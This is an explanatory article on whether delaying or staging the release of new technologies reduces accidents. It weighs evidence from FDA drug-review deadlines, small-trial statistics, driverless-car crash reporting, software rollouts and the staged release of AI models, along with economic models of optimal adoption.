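# Does slower technology deployment reduce accidents? The evidence from drugs, medical devices, driverless cars and AI models

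## What slower deployment means and how accident rates are measured

Slower deployment means delaying a new technology or introducing it gradually, so that people can find its dangers before many users are exposed to them. Regulators impose it when they require years of trials before a company may sell a drug. Companies choose it when they open a driverless taxi service in one district of a city, or give an AI model to a few outside testers before releasing it to the public. Supporters argue that the extra time before release prevents accidents. Critics respond that, during the delay, people keep having accidents with the older technology or go without treatment, and that repeated delays reduce public trust.

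Both sides of the debate over slower deployment tend to conflate waiting longer, learning more, and exposing fewer people at first. A company can learn nothing about a product that sits in a warehouse for a year, but a great deal in a week if ten thousand people are using it and someone is monitoring the results.

### Delay, staged rollout and pause

A delay is a longer wait before anyone outside testing may use a product. In a staged rollout, the maker first releases a product to a few users, in a few places or for a few uses, then widens the release as results come in. A pause is a temporary stop to a product already in use.

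Software engineers have described staged rollout in the most detail. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a scheme for the ride-hailing company Uber. In its example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. Until the last step, an equally large random group keeps the old version, and a statistical test continuously compares the two groups on measures such as app crashes and failed logins. If the new version does worse, the engineers can return everyone to the old one, which in effect pauses the rollout. Once everyone has the feature on the fifth day, there is no comparison group left, so it is harder to tell whether the feature causes problems.

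Releasing a program to fewer users at first means that faults take longer to find. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella, 2022) illustrates this with a model of 50 in-house testers, a first stage of 1,000 users and a full base of 10,000. It assumes that the rate at which faults are found is proportional to the number of people using the program. A fault that would take the testers 200 days to find would then take 10 days to find at the first stage and one day after full release. But a failure at the first stage disrupts at most a tenth of the users. Pritchard and colleagues admit that the assumption is crude, since testers deliberately stress a program and ordinary users don't.

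Software can run for months without revealing a serious fault if nothing triggers it. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took down 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crashes to a mistake that had been on customers' machines since February. One part of the software expected 21 inputs and another supplied only 20. Every test and every earlier update of that type had allowed any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July update made the software read that input, and the machines crashed. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release each such update in stages, with time to watch the results before each wider release and a way to roll back.

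Terminology is less consistent outside software. For drugs, Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, propose a kind of staged rollout in which regulators first license a drug for a small, well-defined group of patients, then widen or narrow the license as evidence arrives. For AI models the usual term is staged release, and there can be different kinds of stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes giving more users access from publishing a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run it independently. OpenAI staged its language model GPT-2 by size, publishing four versions from smallest to largest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, call this both a "staged release" and a "delay of nine months". Both descriptions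 are fair, because anyone who wanted the largest version had to wait. The time between stages is meant for monitoring misuse and studying possible harms, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), so a staged release without that work only delays access.

### Counting accidents, and counting all of them

Comparing these policies requires measuring both exposure and the accident rate. Exposure is the amount of use, such as patients treated or miles driven. The accident rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. A policy that leads fewer people to use a product can reduce the number of accidents without changing the rate.

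Take an invented home heater. A region has 100,000 households, and each heats its home with either an old model or a new one. The old heater causes 3 accidents per 1,000 household-years (one household using it for one year). The new one ships with a hidden valve fault and causes 5. Once the maker repairs the valve, it causes 1. Suppose that a year of ordinary use, even in a tenth of the homes, is enough for the maker to find and repair the fault, and follow the region for three years under five policies:

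- Immediate release: every home gets the new heater at once.
- Delay with learning: everyone waits a year, and testing in that year finds the fault.
- Delay without learning: everyone waits a year, and the heater arrives with its fault.
- Staged rollout: 10,000 homes get the heater in the first year, and all homes after that.
- Pause: every home gets the heater at once, but after six months the maker stops its use for six months to repair it, and households go back to the old model.

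| Policy | New heater: household-years | New heater: accidents | New heater: rate per 1,000 | Old heater: accidents | All accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 300,000 | 700 | 2.3 | 0 | 700 |
| Delay with learning | 200,000 | 200 | 1.0 | 300 | 500 |
| Delay without learning | 200,000 | 600 | 3.0 | 300 | 900 |
| Staged rollout | 210,000 | 250 | 1.2 | 270 | 520 |
| Pause | 250,000 | 450 | 1.8 | 150 | 600 |

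The delay without learning is the case to watch. It cuts accidents with the new heater from 700 to 600, which looks like success, while the rate goes up and the region as a whole suffers 200 more accidents. Any delay reduces early accidents with a new product, since nobody can have an accident with a heater that is not in the house. The real question is whether the delay lowers the rate afterwards, and whether it lowers the total once displaced harm is in the count. Displaced harm is harm that a delay moves to other people, other places or the older technology instead of preventing it. The sum that matters is:

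total harm = (new product's exposure × its accident rate) + (old technology's exposure × its accident rate)

Immediate release leads to (300,000 × 2.33 per 1,000) + (0 × 3 per 1,000), or 700 accidents. A one-year delay with learning leads to (200,000 × 1 per 1,000) + (100,000 × 3 per 1,000), or 500 accidents. The delay is worthwhile because accidents from the new heater fall from 700 to 200 while those from the old one rise from 0 to 300, a net reduction of 200.

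That result depends on the assumption that the faulty new heater is more dangerous than the old one. If the new heater's early accident rate were 2 per 1,000 instead of 5, and nothing else changed, immediate release would lead to 400 accidents and the delay with learning would still lead to 500, even though the delay would still halve the accidents with the new heater. When a year of normal use would have exposed the fault anyway, a year's delay reduces total accidents only if the unrepaired product is more dangerous than whatever people use in the meantime. Much of the disagreement over slower deployment is about that comparison, and people often argue about it without any figure for the old technology.

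The formula treats all accidents as equally bad, so analysts have to count deaths and minor burns separately or give them weights. For a patient with no other treatment, "old technology" means the untreated disease. Eichler and colleagues describe a "treatment window", the period in which a patient can still benefit from a new drug. If about the same number of people fall ill each year, each year without access to the drug means that one year's worth of patients miss their window, whether the disease kills in months or over decades.

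### Why small trials miss rare harms

Testing before launch could easily have missed the heater's fault. In a one-year trial in 100 homes, the maker would expect half an accident on average and would probably see none.

When a trial of n users has no accidents, the highest plausible accident rate (the 95% upper bound) is about 3/n. If each user runs a risk p, the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember this bound whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

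A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a particular harm therefore rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000. If a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, about three in four trials of that size would have no cases, but around 100 people would be harmed once a million had taken the drug.

Many drugs reach the market with less testing. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the 3/n rule, a harm that never appeared in trials of those sizes could still affect up to about 1 in 600 patients taking an ordinary medicine, or 1 in 110 taking an orphan medicine. The yearly median for all new medicines fell from about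 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on.

The bound shrinks only when n grows. A regulator who spends an extra year on the files of the same 3,000 patients does not lower it, though the regulator may spot something that others missed. Following patients for longer can reveal harms that take time to develop, but the numbers here are smaller still. For drugs that people take long-term for conditions that do not threaten life, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends about 1,500 patients, of whom only 100 need to take the drug for a year. A harm that appears only after a year of use could affect up to 3% of patients without appearing in any of those 100. The guidance also states that some risks will become apparent only after approval, when tens of thousands or millions of people use the product.

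The rule gives a ceiling on the risk rather than a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare two options. If 300 people have used a new product without harm, its ceiling is 1 in 100. It would look worse than an older product with a known rate of 1 in 200 merely because few people have tried it. The rule also helps little with harms that are already common. If a drug adds a few heart attacks to the many that patients of that age would have had anyway, the trial will not show zero, and researchers need a large comparison group to see the difference.

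### Three traps in the data

Once a product is on sale, the sample size grows quickly, but injuries are counted less reliably. Researchers seldom have a complete record of them, so they often use post-market safety events (withdrawals, recalls, new warnings and official safety alerts) as a proxy for harm. Each event is a decision someone made after noticing a possible problem, so the number of events depends partly on how hard people look, which is known as detection bias.

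The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving. In the data notes to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one without it, simply because it learns of more. To compare the driverless crashes in these records with those of human drivers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, had to discard 25% of the records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash (IIHS, 2026). It judged 78% of the rest to be milder than the crashes people usually report to the police. Only about one record in six is therefore comparable with human crash statistics, so using the raw count would make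 driverless cars look far worse than they are.

Reports of drug side effects have a similar weakness. Doctors and patients in the United States submit them voluntarily, and FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* lists publicity and time on the market among the things that affect whether they do. A drug that went on sale a year late has had a year less to accumulate reports and warnings, so on any given date it will tend to look safer than an identical drug released on time. A staged rollout with close monitoring can make a product look less safe, because the monitoring picks up accidents that would otherwise go unnoticed.

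Selection is a harder problem, because products do not get quick or slow treatment at random. Reviewers may take longer over a drug that worries them, or hurry a risky one because patients are desperate. According to the 2005 FDA guidance, trials are usually smaller for life-threatening diseases with no good treatment, and a larger trial may be appropriate when early studies raise safety concerns. In Europe, Bouwman and colleagues found a median of 1,349 people studied before a standard approval, 487 before a conditional one (which regulators grant while further data are still to come) and 215 before an approval under exceptional circumstances. If drugs tested on fewer people later cause more harm, the limited testing may be the cause, or the drugs and the diseases they treat may have been more dangerous to begin with.

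In their data, the medicines that later left the market had gone through larger studies than those still on sale, with a median of 1,710 people against 947. The difference could be chance, and the withdrawals were for all reasons, not only safety. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that testing makes drugs dangerous, because makers may test more where they expect a problem.

The simplest mistake in comparing accident records, and probably the most common, is to ignore exposure, meaning how much a technology is used. If one company reports 40 crashes over 10 million miles and another reports 10 over 1 million miles, the first has more crashes but a lower rate, at 4 per million miles compared with 10. NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to submit their mileage or fleet size, and IIHS has asked the agency to start requiring both. The FDA likewise warns that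 its side-effect reports cannot be used to calculate how often a harm occurs, because widely used drugs collect more reports and an unknown share of cases never reaches the agency.

### Natural experiments

The most reliable way to avoid selection is to choose at random who gets a product early, as Uber's engineers can. Regulators can rarely hold back half of all new drugs by lottery, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a product's safety makes one group wait longer than another. Suppose a flood closes the licensing office in one province, and the hypothetical heater goes on sale there a year later than in the province next door. Because the delay had nothing to do with the heater's safety, a later difference in accident rates between the provinces is much better evidence about the effect of the delay. Official target dates for drug decisions can also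 create natural experiments, if some reviews are hurried because the date is near and not because of anything about the drug.

The method works only if the cause of the delay was unrelated to risk, and critics of such studies usually question this assumption first. The method also does not remove detection bias. If hospitals in the flooded province record burns more carefully than hospitals in neighboring provinces, the recorded accident rates will differ even if the heaters are identical.

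## Three views on whether delay prevents harm

Unlike in the heater example, people in real disputes have to guess the old product's accident rate, what hidden faults the new one has and how long it will take to find them. Supporters and critics of delay guess differently. A third group thinks the length of the delay matters less than what can be learned by closely watching a small number of users.

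### Time before release prevents accidents

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, examines the review deadlines (target dates for FDA decisions on drugs) that Congress introduced in 1992. An agency uses time to gather information, consult outsiders and deliberate. If reviewers miss a deadline, everyone sees it and the agency may soon lose funding, whereas the damage to its reputation from approving a dangerous drug is uncertain and may take years to develop. As a deadline nears, managers therefore have a reason to give up some care in order to meet it.

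Carpenter and colleagues compare a drug review deadline to a dean forbidding professors to spend more than 30 minutes grading a term paper. The rule doesn't affect professors who already took 15 minutes, but those who took an hour have to skip something. The concern is therefore with drugs whose reviews would otherwise have run past the deadline. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that "many drugs are approved right up against the deadline", and his team linked those approvals to more safety problems later. Carpenter and colleagues still accept that deadlines may do more good than harm if they bring drugs to patients soon enough.

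Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard who has worked with Carpenter, worries more about thin evidence than about rushed reviewers. Interviewed for *Are Your Medications Safe and Effective*, an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, he criticizes accelerated approval, which the FDA created during the AIDS epidemic. It lets a company sell a drug that improves a laboratory measure, on condition that the company later shows that the drug helps patients. Avorn accepts the original arrangement, but he objects that companies often don't finish the later studies, and that the FDA finds it very hard to get a drug off the market even when the studies fail.

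Avorn's main example is the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA approved it because it lowered levels of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found no evidence that it helped patients. The drug could also cause brain swelling and bleeding. He says it failed because Medicare, hospitals and doctors refused to pay for it or use it.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to a newer FDA program, announced in June 2025, to cut reviews of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Its report *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) calls those timelines "unnecessarily and dangerously short" and predicts more mistakes. It cites a Reuters report that the FDA delayed two of the fast reviews after its own scientists raised concerns about safety and efficacy. The delays support the claim that two months is often too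 little, but they also suggest that reviewers could still get more time when they needed it.

Public Citizen has made this argument since at least 1998, when it surveyed FDA medical officers, the doctors who review drugs. Of the 53 who replied, 64% felt greater pressure to approve drugs, according to slides Abrams showed the agency (*PDUFA Reauthorization Kickoff Meeting*, 2020). Nineteen of them named 27 recently approved drugs that they thought the FDA should have turned down (*Does $760m a Year of Industry Funding Affect the FDA's Drug Approval*, Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2015). These opinions have some value because the reviewers had read the files, but they come from a small group surveyed by an organization that argues for one side, and they don't show how many patients were harmed.

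Few people on this side want to delay every drug. Worst Pills, Best Pills asks for more thorough reviews of most drugs, which offer no breakthrough, and shorter reviews of important advances. That makes sense in terms of total harm, since patients lose little by waiting when a good older drug is available. The newsletter also repeats a "seven year rule", which advises patients to avoid a new non-breakthrough drug until it has been on sale for seven years. The rule can only work if other patients take the drug sooner, because their experience reveals its dangers.

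### Delay moves harm or adds to it

Critics of delay argue that its victims go uncounted. A patient injured by a new drug can complain, sue and appear in the newspapers, but one who dies because a drug is not yet on sale usually does not know it exists. Critics therefore expect regulators to be too slow, because officials avoid the mistakes that other people will notice. Carpenter expects deadlines to make regulators too hasty for much the same reason. Both could be right, since an agency might be too cautious for most of a review and too hasty in its last week.

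The classic example is beta blockers, which doctors give to patients after a heart attack. They reached Europe in 1967 but the United States only in 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumors. According to Econlib, an economics website, critics argued that the delay was unjustified because the drugs would save at least ten thousand lives a year. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, made such delays a political issue in the 1970s by comparing when new drugs arrived in Britain and in the United States. His work helped establish the phrase "drug lag".

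In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the law behind the slowdown, which required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) concluded in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that patients lost far more by going without effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. In an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects and has caused deaths for six decades.

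Peltzman's result concerns money and proof of effectiveness, so it does not directly answer whether longer safety checks prevent accidents. It also covers drugs that were never developed, which are a different loss from drugs that arrive two years late. *Safety Efficacy New Drug Approval*, a 1985 article in the Cato Journal, reports that the number of innovative new drugs fell from an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of that fall the law caused.

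A later critique, *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), also compares the United States with other countries, and FDA-approved uses of drugs with the unapproved ("off-label") uses that doctors prescribe them for. Countries and uses differ in many ways besides the speed of approval, so these comparisons have the selection problem too. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) instead weighs the benefits of the 1992 reform against its harms, and estimates that faster access saved several times as many years of life as were lost to unsafe drugs.

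For driverless cars, the old technology is the human driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves in which waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to hundreds of thousands more American deaths. People keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait, and the cars improve more slowly because they drive fewer miles. The main comparison starts with cars that are already 10% safer than the average driver, which favors early release, as it did in the heater example. Kalra also warns that public anger over a single crash could stop the whole industry, which weakens the case for haste. She thinks the right time to release the cars is probably when they are between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

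### A few watched users can teach more than a long wait

The Swedish orthopedic surgeon Henrik Malchau proposed introducing new joint implants in steps. Laboratory tests come first, then a small clinical study with very precise measurements, then larger studies at several hospitals, and finally a national register that follows patients after general release. An implant may take years to reach wide use under this scheme, but patients are using it and researchers are measuring it for most of that time.

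Solaiman and colleagues released GPT-2 in stages for a similar reason. They wanted to use what they learned from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. They also wanted to give other people time to prepare, and they arranged for four outside organizations to study misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments, rather than a pause in development, to reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

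Avorn also comes close to this position. He would let patients take a promising drug under supervision for two or three years, and then have the FDA either fully approve it or withdraw it. Until then, the company could not sell it to everyone at full price. He and Gans are often on opposite sides of arguments about speed, but both want limited, monitored use followed by a decision.

Releasing a technology to a few people first has two weaknesses. Like a small trial, it will probably miss rare harms, however carefully researchers watch. It also helps predict the harms of a later version only if the early version is similar. A small language model might not be capable enough to help a criminal, which would tell researchers little about what a larger model could do.

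### A model in which time brings knowledge

Economists have modelled this disagreement mathematically. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make the case for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), and a sector that has already switched may then be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

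Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Every quiet year makes it less likely, so people become more confident as time passes. A sector should switch when:

yearly gain from the new technology > chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × value lost in that case

In this model, the gain from using the new technology grows as it improves, and the chance of a disaster shrinks with each year that passes without one. The only reason to delay is that sectors may be unable to switch back to the old technology. If they always could, the new technology should spread as soon as it was better than the old one.

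In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, an old and a new technology start out equally productive, but the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. There is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If it does, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is 20% × 5%, or 1%. Half the sectors that have switched to the new technology by the time disaster strikes cannot switch back.

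In the least dangerous sector, a disaster would cause damage equal to everything the sector produces with the new technology. If the sector cannot switch back, it loses the value of all its future output, which at the model's interest and growth rates is worth 50 times a year's output. In the first year, the expected loss from switching is therefore 1% × 50% × 50, or 25% of a year's output, and the gain is zero, so the sector should wait. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8.4% and the expected loss to 10.5%. The new technology is by then about 13% more productive, so the sector should switch. In the most dangerous sector, where damage would be five times output, the expected loss in year 20 is still 78%, so that sector should wait until about year 43.

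If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years in the model. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress increases the potential damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay loses relatively little. Private firms would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

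The long waits depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% probability of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they assumed the range of damages. A bigger problem is that, in the model, people learn just as much from years without a disaster when nobody uses the technology. Twenty years without any use would still cut the estimated probability of disaster from 20% to 8.4%. That would be absurd for a heater in a warehouse, but it is less strange for AI, since Acemoglu and Lensman expect people to recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread. They acknowledge that early use might reveal the dangers or increase them, and leave both possibilities to later work.

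### A model in which use brings knowledge

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that one assumption. In his two-period model, a planner chooses what share of possible users get the technology in the first period, then chooses again in the second. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of possible users who have it, so 30% use gives a 30% chance and no use gives no chance. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and learning without adoption "lab learning".

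Suppose that a safe technology brings a net benefit of 100 for each year of full use, that a harmful one brings a net loss of 300, and that the chance of harm is one in four. A year of full use is then worth 75 − 75 = 0 on average. Suppose also that a year of lab learning always reveals the harm, and ignore discounting. These invented numbers give the following average totals over two years, if the planner makes the best choice in the second:

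| How people learn | Can they stop using it? | Nobody uses it in year one | Half use it | Everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lab, with time | Yes | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| In the lab, with time | No | 75 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Only through use | Yes | 0 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Only through use | No | 0 | 18.75 | 0 |

Waiting is best when people learn in the lab and cannot stop using the technology once they start, because the planner can find out whether it is safe before anyone is stuck with it. This is the case Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind. When people learn only through use and can stop, waiting is the worst choice. The planner learns nothing from an idle year, whereas a year of full use breaks even on average and lets the planner keep the technology only if it is safe.

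If people can learn about the harm only through use, and users cannot stop once they start, the best choice in this example is to start with half of users. Even a somewhat pessimistic planner should experiment. If the chance of harm were 27%, a year of full use would lose 8 on average, but starting with about 45% of users would still be better than never starting. An optimistic planner, though, should adopt less in the first year than if there were nothing to learn.

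Which row applies depends on the product. Gans thinks lab learning works when lab conditions resemble real use, as with drugs and building codes, and less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. Like Acemoglu and Lensman, he uses schools as an example. AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, then help them through personal tutoring. A short trial would show only the first effect. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried about them.

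The model gives less support than one might expect to the small experiments that Gans recommends elsewhere. When people can stop using the technology, half use is worth 37.5 and full use 75, because the chance of discovering the harm rises in proportion to the number of users. Small experiments do well when a few users reveal most of what many would. If a tenth of users were enough to reveal the harm for certain, starting with a tenth would be worth 67.5 in the last row, where nobody can stop. That is far better than the 18.75 from starting with half, and almost as good as a perfect laboratory. The case for staged rollout therefore depends on how quickly a small group reveals a danger, which varies with the product and the type of harm.

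Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They note that some side effects become visible only after enough time at a given level of use, so neither a long wait nor a sudden wide release would reveal them early. They propose a cap on how much use may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how much risk it is willing to take. In their model, the company is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, society benefits and the regulator never needs to speed it up. The proof assumes that use can never shrink, and it leaves open where to set the cap and how to enforce it.

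### Five questions that divide the three views

1. Does more time find dangers? Carpenter and Public Citizen think that reviewers in a hurry miss things they would otherwise catch. For that to matter, the extra months have to change a decision or a warning label, and the dangers have to be visible in the evidence that reviewers already have or can still get.

2. Does small first exposure make wide use safer? Malchau and Gans expect it to, provided that the harm appears among a small number of users and that someone is ready to act on it. If the next stage begins on schedule whatever the results, the early users have taken a risk for nothing.

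3. Who is harmed in the meantime? Peltzman, Wardell, and Kalra and Groves point to patients without a drug and to people killed by human drivers.

4. Does holding back work when rivals can release? The FDA can keep a drug off the whole American market, but a company that withholds an AI model controls only its own copy. Solaiman and colleagues report that students rebuilt GPT-2 independently. One decided against publishing his version, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible.

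5. Does delay cost trust? Critics of delay say that people lose faith in institutions that keep them waiting. Public Citizen says that the FDA's fast-review program has eroded confidence in the agency, and Kalra fears the backlash after a crash. If they are right, haste can cost trust too, and a badly timed release could lead to a longer delay than the one it avoided.

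## Do faster drug reviews let through more dangerous drugs?

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 sped up FDA drug reviews. Drug companies pay the agency a fee with each application, and in return it aims to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, those expected to be a clear advance over existing treatments, and 12 months (later cut to 10) for the rest. Review times fell from about 24 months in 1992 to 14 months in 2002. The act caused about two-thirds of that fall, according to an estimate by Berndt and colleagues (2005) cited in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008).

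### Before and after the 1992 act

The simplest test is to compare drugs approved before and after the act. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) does this with up to 16 years of follow-up. Of the drugs approved before the act, 21.2% later got a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 26.7% of those approved after it, a rate about a quarter higher.

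The researchers were right to say that they could not establish causality. The act changed more than the speed of reviews. Fees paid for more reviewers, which should have made reviews safer, and Grabowski and Wang note that companies also began testing new drugs on more patients. But more drugs now reached American patients first, so the FDA had less experience from abroad to learn from. The agency may also have become quicker to issue boxed warnings, which would have given the same drug a worse record in 2000 than in 1980.

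Other before-and-after comparisons found no change. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings, and Berndt and colleagues found that the share of new drugs withdrawn stayed the same. These results don't rule out a modest increase. Only 12 of the 293 drugs that Grabowski and Wang studied were withdrawn, so a 25% increase would mean about three more withdrawals.

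### Slow and fast reviews compared drug by drug

*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) examined whether drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious side effects sent to the FDA. It covered drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and adjusted for how widely people used each drug, how novel it was, and the age, sex and condition of its patients. The 310 drugs had 96,751 serious reports in their first two years, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US health research agency that helped fund the study. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reports and 11% more reported deaths. Average review time fell by about 14 months over the period, so on this estimate faster reviews would account for a rise of about 17% in serious reports.

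Grabowski and Wang ran a similar analysis on 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and found no significant link between review time and reports of serious side effects. Novelty mattered much more: a priority drug had 57 more of these reports a year than an otherwise similar standard drug, and the average for all drugs was 60. Priority drugs also get the fastest reviews, so if a study adjusts poorly for novelty, the risks of new kinds of treatment will look like effects of faster review.

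Olson adjusted for novelty too, so that adjustment can't fully explain the disagreement. About 31% of Olson's drugs entered review before the act, compared with 18% of Grabowski and Wang's, so Olson had more of the old, very slow reviews to compare with. Olson also estimated drug use from a federal survey of medical spending, whereas Grabowski and Wang had sales figures for pharmacies and hospitals. Grabowski and Wang's main analysis measured proportional changes in review time, so a cut from 48 months to 24 counted the same as a cut from 12 to 6.

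When Grabowski and Wang measured review time in plain months instead, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year. That is 10% of the average of 12, close to Olson's figure. They suspected that a few extreme drugs produced this result, and it did not hold for serious reports in general or for hospitalizations. One drug can distort such data badly. The abortion pill mifepristone, for example, spent 54 months under review amid political controversy, and it had a very high number of reports per pill sold because each patient takes a single pill.

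The two studies do agree that drugs sold abroad for longer before their American launch had fewer reports of serious harm. Grabowski and Wang estimated about 20 fewer serious reports a year for a drug that reached America 12 months after its launch abroad. During the delay, American regulators and doctors could learn from what happened to patients taking the drug in other countries.

### The dispute over deadlines

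The review deadline looked like a better test than the length of reviews, because Congress set it without regard to any particular drug. The deadline clearly affected the timing of FDA decisions. Carpenter and colleagues found that, among priority drugs still awaiting approval, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month of review as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the 12th month under the first deadline and in the 10th after Congress shortened it, and neither peak existed before 1992.

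In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved close to the deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. According to the newsletter item *News Briefs*, the drugs approved close to the deadline included Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Rezulin, a diabetes drug withdrawn because of liver damage.

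The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter conceded that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings", but said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures showed that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline received a boxed warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

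Those percentages work out to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A threefold difference between groups of that size is unlikely to be chance. But if four of the 13 were wrongly included, the comparison would be 10% against 5%, which chance could plausibly explain, so the two sides argued hard over a handful of warnings.

Carpenter and colleagues published another analysis in 2012, covering 337 drugs and adjusting for more factors: the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. They also had more safety alerts. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few events. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings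 and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Two findings count against the possibility that drugs approved just before the deadline were riskier to begin with. That could happen without any rushing, because a drug with a clean record may be approved early while reviewers question one with worrying liver tests until the last week. But according to *News Briefs*, drugs that missed the deadline also had fewer later problems than those approved just before it, although we would expect the most troublesome applications to run late. Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline approvals with drugs approved at the same point in their reviews before deadlines existed, and the result still held.

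A reviewer hurrying through the last weeks of a review could approve a useful drug with a poor label. The label tells doctors the dose, the dangers and who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time at the end of a review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the label. Carpenter and colleagues found some evidence that drugs approved near the deadline were less likely to go before an advisory committee, but it was statistically significant in only one of their two models. They did not claim that deadlines had injured more patients, because side-effect reports are too unreliable to show that.

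Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 paper, also replied to this one, with Schick and Lanthier, in *Time Enough for Safety*. They objected that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious confounding variables and that the data still contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding other plausible variables, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant".

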